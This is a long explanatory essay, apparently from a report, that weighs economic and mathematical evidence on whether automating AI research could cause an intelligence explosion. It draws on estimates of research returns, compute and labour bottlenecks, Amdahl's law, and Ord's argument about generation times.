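The advantage appears only at sizes that no computer will ever meet. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the exponent in OpenAI's result as at most a constant times

n · log log n / √(log n)

This is still half of n when n is 2^256, a 78-digit number, if we leave out the constant and use base-2 logarithms. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's method with the best bound simply tries every combination on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the method in today's practical solvers. An engineer who uses such a solver to check a chip therefore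 gained nothing from the refutation.

The result also gives no faster method for most hard problems. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take about 2^n steps for n cities. A programmer can translate the problem into 3-SAT, but Fortnow explains that the translation adds too many variables. If n cities became n² variables, for instance, the new method could take longer than the old one. Many other results about hardness assumed the hypothesis and have now lost that support, though they may still be true.

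The refutation matters to the debate about designing AI mostly as a lesson about evidence. In a draft written two years earlier and published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch discussed why people believe in such barriers. One reason was that many people had looked for faster methods and failed, which he noted was not mathematical evidence. With 3-SAT, people had mistaken the limits of human researchers for a limit of the problem. A sceptic who argues that designing better minds must be hard because people find it hard could be making the same mistake.

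AI systems have confirmed some barriers too. In November 2026 both companies' systems proved that VP and VNP, the counterparts of P and NP for algebraic calculations, are different. Another result from that month matters for neural networks, which spend much of their computing time multiplying tables of numbers. With the usual method, doubling the sides of the tables takes eight times the work. In October, OpenAI's AI had found a method that takes about 4.8 times the work, because its number of steps grows only slightly faster than N^2.25, where N is the length of a side. Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that OpenAI then proved that no method can have an exponent below 2.25. Despite this limit, designers can still build faster chips or networks that need fewer multiplications.

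OpenAI released its AI's solutions to 372 major open problems in early October. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, responded that the AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems it was given, and that none of the results brought P versus NP any closer to being solved. In December Fortnow still expected not to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A reader replied that AI might soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematics in months, and that nobody could be so confident about what people would fail to prove in hundreds of years.

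An answer to P versus NP would not settle whether an intelligence explosion is possible. If P equals NP, the resulting polynomial-time algorithms might still be too slow to use. If they differ, practical solvers and neural networks could keep working well on the problems designers face. Neither proof would give the exponent in Naam's law, which people can estimate only by measuring how much effort AI improvements take.

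## Estimates of the returns to AI research

Whether automated AI research on fixed hardware would speed up or slow down depends on the value of r for AI. Other fields are a poor guide because r varies widely among them. The figures of Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about 5 for computer chips and about 0.3 for the whole American economy. Most published estimates for AI lie a little above 1, the threshold for an explosion, but most also have margins of error that reach below 1.

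### Comparing two growth rates

When research effort and technology both grow steadily, Jones's equation makes r equal to the ratio of their growth rates:

r = doublings of efficiency per year / doublings of research input per year

Efficiency doubles when AI software needs half as much computing power to do the same task equally well. Suppose this happens every six months while the number of researchers doubles every year. Each doubling of the researchers then brings two doublings of efficiency, so r is 2. If the number of researchers had to double every three months to achieve the same progress, r would be 0.5.

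Estimates of r, the returns to AI research, need to count every input that produced the gains. Laboratories improve their algorithms partly by running experiments, and the stock of chips for experiments has grown quickly. Counting only staff may therefore understate the growth in research input and make the estimate of r too high.

The calculation also assumes that AI systems doing the research would find each improvement as hard as people did. They might find it easier, since they would escape most of the burden of knowledge. And it assumes that the past gains would have come even if hardware had stayed the same, a situation nobody has observed.

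### The first estimates

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho published some of the first estimates in 2024, treating each field separately. Tadepalli's list of the main results gives their figure for computer chess as 0.83 (95 percent interval 0.53 to 1.12), which means that chess programmers needed about 1.2 doublings of research for each doubling of efficiency. If AI research followed the same pattern, progress would slow down even after the research was automated.

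Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought were more optimistic about the returns in March 2025. They collected measurements of how quickly AI software had become more efficient:

- **Image recognition.** The computing power needed to run the best systems at a fixed accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled every 15 months.
- **Translation and games.** Training efficiency doubled every four to six months for translation, every four months for Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota. These figures came from rougher analyses of shorter periods.
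- **Language models.** Training efficiency doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. The cost of running a model of fixed ability halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021.

Eth and Davidson relied mostly on the evidence from language models, because they expected automated researchers to be language models and because that training study used the most data. They thought the eight-month doubling time was too long, since it left out improvements made after the main training, such as better prompts and further training for particular jobs. One such improvement often had the same effect as five times the computing power. They thought the 3.6-month figure was too short, because some of the fall in costs came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running a model.

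The value of r depends heavily on which doubling time is used for efficiency. If research staff doubles every 9.7 months, as Tadepalli estimates for the leading laboratories, r is 1.2 when efficiency doubles every eight months, 1.6 when it doubles every six and 2.7 when it doubles every 3.6. Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4. They also suspected that efficiency captured less than half of software progress, because AI had become useful more through new abilities than through lower costs.

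In their survey of algorithms of all kinds, not just those for AI, close to half of the families had hardly become more efficient over several decades. A field of software can therefore run out of improvements, or at least out of ones that people can find.

Later in 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden produced estimates from computer vision data, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced estimates for both vision and language models. The table gives the results as Tadepalli reports them.

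| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

### Why cheap AI labour is not enough

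All these estimates treat software progress as a single quantity. In October 2026 Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, estimated separate returns for the efficiency of AI systems and for their capability, meaning the share of research tasks they can do. Both returns have to exceed 1 for an explosion.

In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, such as choosing a question, writing code and interpreting a result. People can do all of these tasks, and AI systems can do some of them. The table applies the model's formula to a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers. The first column gives the amount of AI labour, measured by the number of researchers it could replace on the tasks it can do. The other columns give the laboratory's total research capacity, also measured in researchers.

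| AI labour | If AI can do half the tasks | If AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 5,500 | 68,000 |
| 10 million | 5,900 | 315,000 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, increasing AI labour a hundredfold, from 100,000 to 10 million, adds almost nothing to capacity. People still have to do the other half, so capacity can never rise much above 5,900, however cheap AI becomes. Greater capability also adds almost nothing in the first row, where AI labour is worth only 1,000 researchers. The laboratory has the equivalent of 2,000 researchers in all, and letting AI work on more kinds of task spreads the same labour more thinly.

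The figures depend on how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Nobody has measured this for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows a value of 0.61 from models of the wider economy. At zero, research would go no faster than its slowest task, and at 1 or above, a shortage of human work could not prevent an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied the related question of whether computing power can replace researchers and got opposite answers from two versions of their model.

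### Measuring both returns

For efficiency, Tadepalli uses the same ratio as earlier researchers. AI software becomes twice as efficient about every 9.0 months and laboratory staff doubles every 9.7 months, which gives

efficiency returns = 9.7 / 9.0 ≈ 1.07

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones machines can do. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans if an AI system can complete it with a 50% success rate. This has doubled every 131 days since 2023. To estimate the share of research that AI can do, Tadepalli also needs to know how much research time people spend on tasks of each length. A system that can handle one-day tasks can do most of the work if most of it consists of such tasks, but very little if most of it consists of six-month projects.

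Tadepalli estimates the spread from 96 tasks on which METR timed skilled people. On the resulting curve, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. If 40 percent of research needs people today, the next doubling leaves 16 percent and the one after that about 6 percent. Better software accounts for 46 percent of the growth in the horizon. The rest comes from more computing power, which doesn't count towards a software intelligence explosion.

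The estimate for capability returns is 3.45. If the total research done so far doubles, AI systems become about 2.1 times as efficient, and the limit set by the remaining human tasks rises about 11-fold. Both gains exceed the doubling needed to maintain the pace of progress, though the efficiency gain does so only slightly.

All the inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. In 95 percent of these draws the efficiency returns lay between 0.45 and 2.52 and the capability returns between 0.60 and 8.22. The outcomes were as follows:

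- Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws, which means an explosion.
- Capability passed but efficiency failed in 37 percent.
- Efficiency passed but capability failed in 7 percent.
- Both failed in 7 percent.

Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent figure reflects the ranges chosen for the inputs and is not the probability of an explosion. The evidence behind those ranges is too noisy to support a precise figure. A firmer result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the draws. No explosion occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, while one occurs in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

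Even if the central estimate is right, the explosion would begin slowly. With λ at 0.7, r at 1.07 and full automation, each doubling of efficiency would take only 3 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling took a year, the first ten would take 8.7 years instead of 10, and the pace would not double until software had become millions of times as efficient. Growth with an r this close to 1 would be hard to tell apart from steady exponential growth.

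### Doubts about the two measures

The capability estimate rests on little data. The curve for long tasks comes from 15 tasks of more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours, while much of a researcher's most important work takes weeks or months. The capability returns drop to about 1.4 when Tadepalli fits the curve to all tasks over one hour instead, and to about the same level if research can go no faster than its slowest task. Both changes together bring the returns below 1, to about 0.5.

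METR's tasks may also be easier than real research, because they have a clear goal and a program can score most of them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's results with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

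A constant gap of that size does not change Tadepalli's result, since the calculation uses only the horizon's growth rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. For the capability returns to fall below 1, the horizon would have to take about 15 months to double, instead of 131 days. Five months of data from one company cannot establish such a slow trend.

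The division into efficiency and capability is open to objection. Eth and Davidson had already called the distinction fuzzy in 2025, because a developer who learns to train models more efficiently can use the saving to train a larger model with new abilities. Conversely, Tadepalli says that using ten to a hundred times as much computing power for training can produce a model that does the same work for about a tenth of the running cost. If a laboratory can trade progress on one measure for progress on the other, slow progress in efficiency may be less of an obstacle than the model implies.

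Tadepalli's model also treats any improvement in quality as a gain in efficiency. A system that chooses research questions better than any person performs no new task, so it counts only as a more efficient version of a system that chooses them adequately. Tadepalli criticised the standard model for a similar assumption, that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one, though here the assumption applies only within a single task. Tadepalli's model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

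The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that if experiments counted as research input, that input would double about every seven months instead of every 9.7. The efficiency returns would then be 0.8, and the central estimate would point to a slowdown.

### Naam's estimate and the model behind it

A month before Tadepalli's paper, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". Naam still expected very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

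Naam's chart of the loop's strength refers to a model that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) present in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They follow one trip round the loop. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model helps researchers get more done, and the researchers find better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The calculation has three steps:

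1. Algorithmic efficiency and research input both grow about threefold a year, so r is about 1.
2. Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15 percent more efficiency, if computing power stays the same.
3. With r at 1, finding that 15 percent takes about 15 percent more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

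Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded.

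By this calculation the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong, which is below Naam's range of five to ten times. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would mean that each point adds 2 to 4 percent and the loop has to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong. Engineers' work is also only part of what research needs. If it makes up a third of research input and computing power makes up the rest, a fourfold gain for engineers raises total research effort by only about 60 percent, or 3 percent a point, and the loop would have to be about five times as strong. Naam's range is therefore plausible, but it depends on assumptions less favourable to an explosion than those in the paper's calculation.

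The disagreement with Tadepalli comes mainly from what each model estimates, since both put the returns to research, r, near 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure how much each improvement in AI has recently helped researchers, while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli calculates where the process leads if AI keeps taking over tasks at the recent rate. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself in 2026 but become strong enough later, as machines take over more tasks.

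Cunningham and colleagues expect AI's effect on researchers' productivity to strengthen. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so an average over a year and a half can understate what the latest models add. Two of the paper's authors called its calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026) and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

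Their paper also divides AI's abilities differently from Tadepalli's, separating narrow abilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI might become very good at making programs faster, where a computer can check the result, without improving much at less clearly defined work. The feedback loop could then produce runaway gains in algorithmic efficiency while the rest of the economy progressed much more slowly.

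In November 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas studied the returns to AI research through research spending. According to Smith's (2026) summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit has cost more than the last. Garicano and Imas conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely but does not rule it out, as the figures for chips show.

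### Why efficiency progress is so uncertain

Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. The estimate of this rate combines four measurements, and the table shows the r that each would give alone.

| What researchers measured | Period | Efficiency gain per year | Resulting r |
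|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open language models at a fixed score on a science test | 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models to a fixed performance | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | From 2012 | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model training gains that do not depend on scale | 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

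The first measurement is closest to the quantity used in the model, because the cost of running AI systems determines how many automated researchers a laboratory can afford. But it is based on the prices of a few AI models over a short period, so Tadepalli gives it half the weight and splits the other half equally among the rest. Without the last measurement, the estimate of efficiency returns would be about 1.26 instead of 1.07.

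That last figure comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who in 2025 retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. Extrapolating to the largest training runs, they estimated that the innovations they studied made training about 6,900 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes that improve efficiency far more in large training runs than in small ones, and a factor of only 2.6 came from changes that help equally at any scale.

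This matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which the amount of hardware stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further adds nothing until the developer gets more computing power. Past efficiency gains would then be a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve with fixed hardware, and the true r could be far below 1.

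They also suggest a more hopeful explanation for the same data. Laboratories expected to have much more computing power every year, so they had little reason to look for methods other than those that work well at large scale. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might turn to improvements that work at the existing scale, though nobody knows how many of those there are.

Other recent estimates of efficiency gains are much higher than the ones Tadepalli combines. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) puts the gains at about sixfold a year. Ho's February 2026 estimate, which covers every stage of training, is tenfold. With the same growth in staff, a sixfold gain would give an r of about 2.1 and a tenfold gain about 2.7.

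Researchers outside the laboratories usually infer efficiency by comparing a model's abilities with the computing power used to train it, an amount they often have to guess. Cunningham and colleagues describe these estimates as uncertain for models since 2024.

Outsiders who overestimate the computation used to train a model can miss much of the progress in efficiency. Suppose a new model would have taken 8 × 10^26 operations to train with last year's methods. An outsider who believes the company used 4 × 10^26 will conclude that efficiency has doubled. If the company really used 10^26, efficiency has risen eightfold. But if outsiders overestimate the computation for every model by the same factor, their estimate of efficiency's growth rate will still be correct. Overestimates therefore make r look too low only if that factor has grown over time.

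The companies could settle much of this but have commercial reasons not to. A passage about Claude quoted by the programmer Willison (2026) describes "compute multipliers" as a competitive advantage that is hard to replicate. A fourfold multiplier, for example, lets a company train the same model with a quarter of the computing power. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that when METR assessed Anthropic's progress in November 2026, the company redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend running AI systems for their own research.

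The growth of research input is uncertain too. The leading laboratories more than double their staff each year, but Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grows by only about 23 percent a year. If the laboratories mainly hire people who were already doing AI research elsewhere, the sector's figure may be the better one to use, and it gives efficiency returns of about 4.4.

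Counting the work that AI systems already do would instead lower estimates of r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If those models contributed much to recent gains in efficiency, research input grew faster than the number of employees, and dividing the gains by staff growth alone overestimates r.

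## Steps that cannot be hurried

Some steps in research take a fixed amount of time, no matter how many AI researchers are available. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 days, with 90 spent reading, planning and writing code, and 10 spent waiting for an experiment to finish. An AI system that does the researcher's part ten times as fast cuts the project to 19 days, and one that does it a thousand times as fast cuts it to just over 10. Even an infinitely fast system would have to wait 10 days for the experiment, so the project can go at most ten times as fast.

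Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If nobody can shorten a share h of the working time, and the rest goes s times as fast, the whole project goes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times as fast. However large s becomes, this never exceeds 1/h. Thorstad used the same arithmetic when he listed bottlenecks among his reasons to doubt an explosion.

The law assumes the project needs the same experiment as before. A cleverer researcher can't make that experiment run faster, but might get the same answer from a shorter one, or work it out without an experiment. How much this helps depends on how well thinking can replace experimenting.

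### How well one input can replace another

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. A carmaker with a thousand wheels and one engine can build only one car. Wheels can't replace engines, so σ is zero. A power station that can burn either coal or gas has a high σ.

In AI research, the inputs are researchers, human or artificial, and computing power for experiments. A standard formula combines them into total research effort:

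F = [γ · C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

C is the computing power available for experiments, L is the number of researchers, and γ (gamma) is the weight given to computing power. When σ is 1, the formula becomes C^γ · L^(1−γ).

The table shows what happens when the number of researchers grows and computing power does not. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

| Researchers | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
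|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| 1 million | 1 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a fixed ceiling, however many researchers are added. There is no ceiling if σ is 1 or more, though at σ = 1 each additional researcher adds less than the one before.

The ceiling can be high even when σ is below 1. With equal weights, it is twice the starting effort if σ is 0.5, about three times if σ is 0.61 (the value Tadepalli borrowed for research tasks), and 512 times if σ is 0.9. At 0.9, an explosion could continue for a long time before a shortage of computing power stopped it.

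### Whether computing power limits AI research

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. A company that could easily replace researchers with computing power should therefore have used much more computing power per employee.

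On this basis, Whitfill and Wu found that computing power and researchers can easily replace each other. When pay rose by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6 percent, which puts σ at 2.58.

They then repeated the estimate, counting experiments instead of computing power. Researchers often need to test an idea on a model nearly as large as the company's best one, because some methods work in small models but fail in large ones. The best models have grown so fast that such a test has become more expensive even though computing has become cheaper. If computing costs a tenth as much but a leading model uses a thousand times as much of it, a full-size test costs a hundred times as much. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The formula does not allow a negative value, but the margin of error includes zero, at which extra researchers add nothing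 unless they can also run more experiments.

The two results have opposite consequences for a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays fixed:

- If σ is above 1, the earlier test applies, and progress accelerates when r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1 and computing power has half the weight, extra researchers count for less and r has to exceed 2.
- If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate indefinitely only if β is negative, which means that research gets easier as it advances.

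Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β, which would mean research gets easier as it advances, fairly implausible because even a fixed human staff would then produce an intelligence explosion. Bloom and colleagues found that research was getting harder in almost every field they measured.

Neither estimate of σ is reliable. The one based on raw computing power uses better data, but if raw computing power were the right measure, adjusting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result. The one based on experiments relies on a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as for training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu assumed that this ratio held for every company in every year, which implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed. They accept that the estimate could be badly wrong.

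AI systems might also get around the limit. A laboratory that can predict the result of a full-size test from one a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu assume that skill at such predictions stays constant. If AI researchers were better at them than people, they could run a larger number of useful experiments on the same hardware.

### Tasks that only people can do

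Human labour can be a bottleneck too. Charles Jones, who devised the growth equation, calls tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that computers calculate very quickly, but people "must still decide what matrix to invert, what hypothesis to test".

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much weak links could slow growth in the whole economy. They set σ between tasks at 0.3, so that plenty of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. Suppose machines become infinitely good at a set of tasks that now accounts for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

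(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that work people could do remotely on a computer makes up about a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in all of that work would raise output by less than a fifth.

Growth therefore depends much more on machines taking over new tasks than on their getting better at the tasks they already do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the automation of new tasks had stopped in 1950, American businesses would have lost at least 87 percent of their later productivity growth, even if existing kinds of machines had kept improving.

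They simulate the future under two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

| | AI continues past automation | All machines improve as fast as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly productivity growth | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Initial yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people | 1.7% | 4% |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
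| Explosion, if machines can eventually do everything | Not within 75 years | By about 2060 |

If people must always do some tasks, neither simulation produces an explosion. Jones and Tonetti suggest that helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, or running a kindergarten class, may need people for decades. If people always had to do 5 percent of tasks and machines became infinitely good at the rest, output would rise less than fourfold. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year.

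The March 2026 draft states that its numbers may change. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critic of the paper already gives a figure of 13 percent growth by 2040 for the fast simulation, but expects at least 30 percent because machines will take over tasks sooner. The simulations also rely on an uncertain history. Jones and Tonetti had no record of when machines took over each task, so they asked ChatGPT to estimate it. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines' productivity could have grown as little as 0.1 percentage points faster than people's, rather than 3.6.

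*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that progress could be much faster. In its model, research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these two effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research, with 5 percent automation elsewhere, leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this in the model if machines take over tasks fast enough.

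Under Amdahl's law, the work still done by people limits how much automation can speed up research, so the speed of automation matters a great deal. If people do 10 percent of the work at their usual speed, research can go at most ten times as fast. The limit rises to twenty times if their share falls to 5 percent, and to forty times if it falls to 2.5 percent. If their share halves every year, the limit doubles every year.

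In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, the share of tasks left to people would take about 17 years to halve at the initial rate of decline. Tadepalli's estimates for AI research imply a halving time of only about 100 days. The simulation covers the whole economy, including nursing and building work, whereas Tadepalli considered only work that researchers do on a computer. Weak links could therefore hold back the economy for decades but AI research for much less time. But Tadepalli's figure comes from tasks that took skilled people less than a day, and the last human tasks in AI research may be much harder to automate.

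### Friction inside laboratories

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI systems to become central to AI research without causing runaway progress. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), he predicts that three kinds of friction will keep progress "more linear than exponential."

AI systems are best at improving a single score, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and a model with a better score is often no more useful to the people who work with it. Lambert thinks that more than 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He also recalls that "AutoML", software that searched for better network designs automatically, caused excitement while he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022 but never changed his job.

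Lambert also worries that someone has to give the AI systems useful work. One researcher can gain a lot from three or four AI agents working on different parts of a problem. Some people can manage thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 worthwhile tasks every day. Lambert expects AI systems to have the same difficulty when they manage other AI systems, because similar models tend to produce similar ideas.

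Finally, computing power is expensive, and managers have to decide who gets it. Lambert considers this a smaller but permanent obstacle, because he doubts that any company would let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of computing power without supervision.

These are an experienced researcher's judgements, and he offers no measurements of the friction. Research could also accelerate despite a loss at each step. If better AI could double the pace of research but friction removed half of that gain, research would still go 50 percent faster, and the next model would arrive sooner.

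In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026), head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, derives a condition for an explosion from the difficulty of using many researchers at once. Under Jones's equation with λ at 0.7, a workforce a million times as large makes progress almost 16,000 times as fast, and enlarging the workforce further can speed up progress without limit. Trammell finds the absence of a limit implausible. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

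Better tools can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time. An accurate simulation of the factory, for instance, would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and the outcome depends on how fast they improve:

- If they keep up with the growth in research effort, the standard result holds, and r above 1 leads to an explosion.
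- If they improve faster than the technology as a whole but more slowly than research effort, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may make that growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Hardly anyone has studied how quickly these tools improve. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. He expects a large one-time gain when machines replace people, because AI systems can share code and records without years of training. He also thinks developers could eventually make AI researchers' thinking more varied than a human team's.

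### The time each generation takes

Some work has to happen in order, however well researchers divide the rest. If each experiment takes ten days and builds on the result of the last, a laboratory can do 36 in a year. With more computing power, it could run a thousand versions of each experiment at once and keep the best, but it could still do only 36 rounds a year.

Ord considers how this affects an intelligence explosion. He calls the time needed to get from one AI system to its improved successor the generation time. He finds that it matters more than the size of each improvement in determining whether growth can reach infinity.

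Ord begins with the equations. In Jones's equation, growth that is faster than exponential always becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord shows that this is a result of using a simple power of A, and gives a different equation:

dA/dt = A · log A

This is the same form as the second version of Felten's model, in which a smarter designer adds a larger percentage each year. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It eventually overtakes every exponential curve but remains finite at every date. If dA/dt = A² instead, with the same starting value, A becomes infinite after half a unit of time. Kurzweil preferred the A · log A form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

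This exception covers only a narrow range of equations between exponential growth and growth to infinity, so it would matter little on its own. But all these equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas AI systems improve in steps. A company trains a model, uses it in research and then trains the next one.

Suppose each generation adds A² to the level of the one before, where A is that earlier level. Starting from 2, the next four levels are 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The level rises very quickly, but it is still finite after any finite number of generations. If each generation takes at least a month, there can be no more than twelve in a year, so the level cannot become infinite in that time, however much each one adds.

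Ord proves that a mathematical singularity requires an endless series of generations whose times add up to a finite total and whose gains add up to more than any finite amount. The total time is finite if each generation takes half as long as the last. If the generations take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their times also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. The first thousand generations take about 7.5 years, the first million about 14, and the total grows without limit.

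Larger gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If generation times follow the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, there is no singularity even if every generation multiplies A by a vast and rapidly growing number. If they shrink slightly faster than this, A can reach infinity even if the gains get smaller, provided the gains do not shrink too quickly.

Rising growth rates therefore do not show that infinity is near. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than exponentially forever but would still be finite at every date.

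### What keeps the loop from shrinking

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. In his examples of improvement loops, developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, designing a better way to train a new model takes months, and rewriting the software around an existing model can take seconds. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so they probably run out of improvements unless the slower ones also produce something new.

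Training is slow partly because its steps have to happen in order. Each correction to a network's weights starts from the weights that the previous correction produced. If training takes a million corrections and each takes a second, it lasts almost twelve days. More chips can process more examples for each correction, but they can't make the later corrections before the earlier ones. Faster chips or better methods can shorten the process, and AI systems may find such methods. Ord expects these improvements to shorten training for a while, until it reaches a minimum time that nobody can reduce.

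If generation time has a minimum and each generation is better by the same percentage, Ord expects the following phases:

1. While people do the research, progress is exponential at roughly its old pace.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation time reaches its minimum, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
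4. AI systems approach some upper limit, and progress levels off.

A minimum time per generation rules out a singularity in the mathematical sense, but not the upheaval that futurists mean by the word. If the minimum were a month and each generation were 50 percent better than the last, AI systems would become about 130 times better in a year. Ord also warns that even if research ran only ten times as fast and never sped up further, each year would bring a decade of progress, which could still be dangerous.

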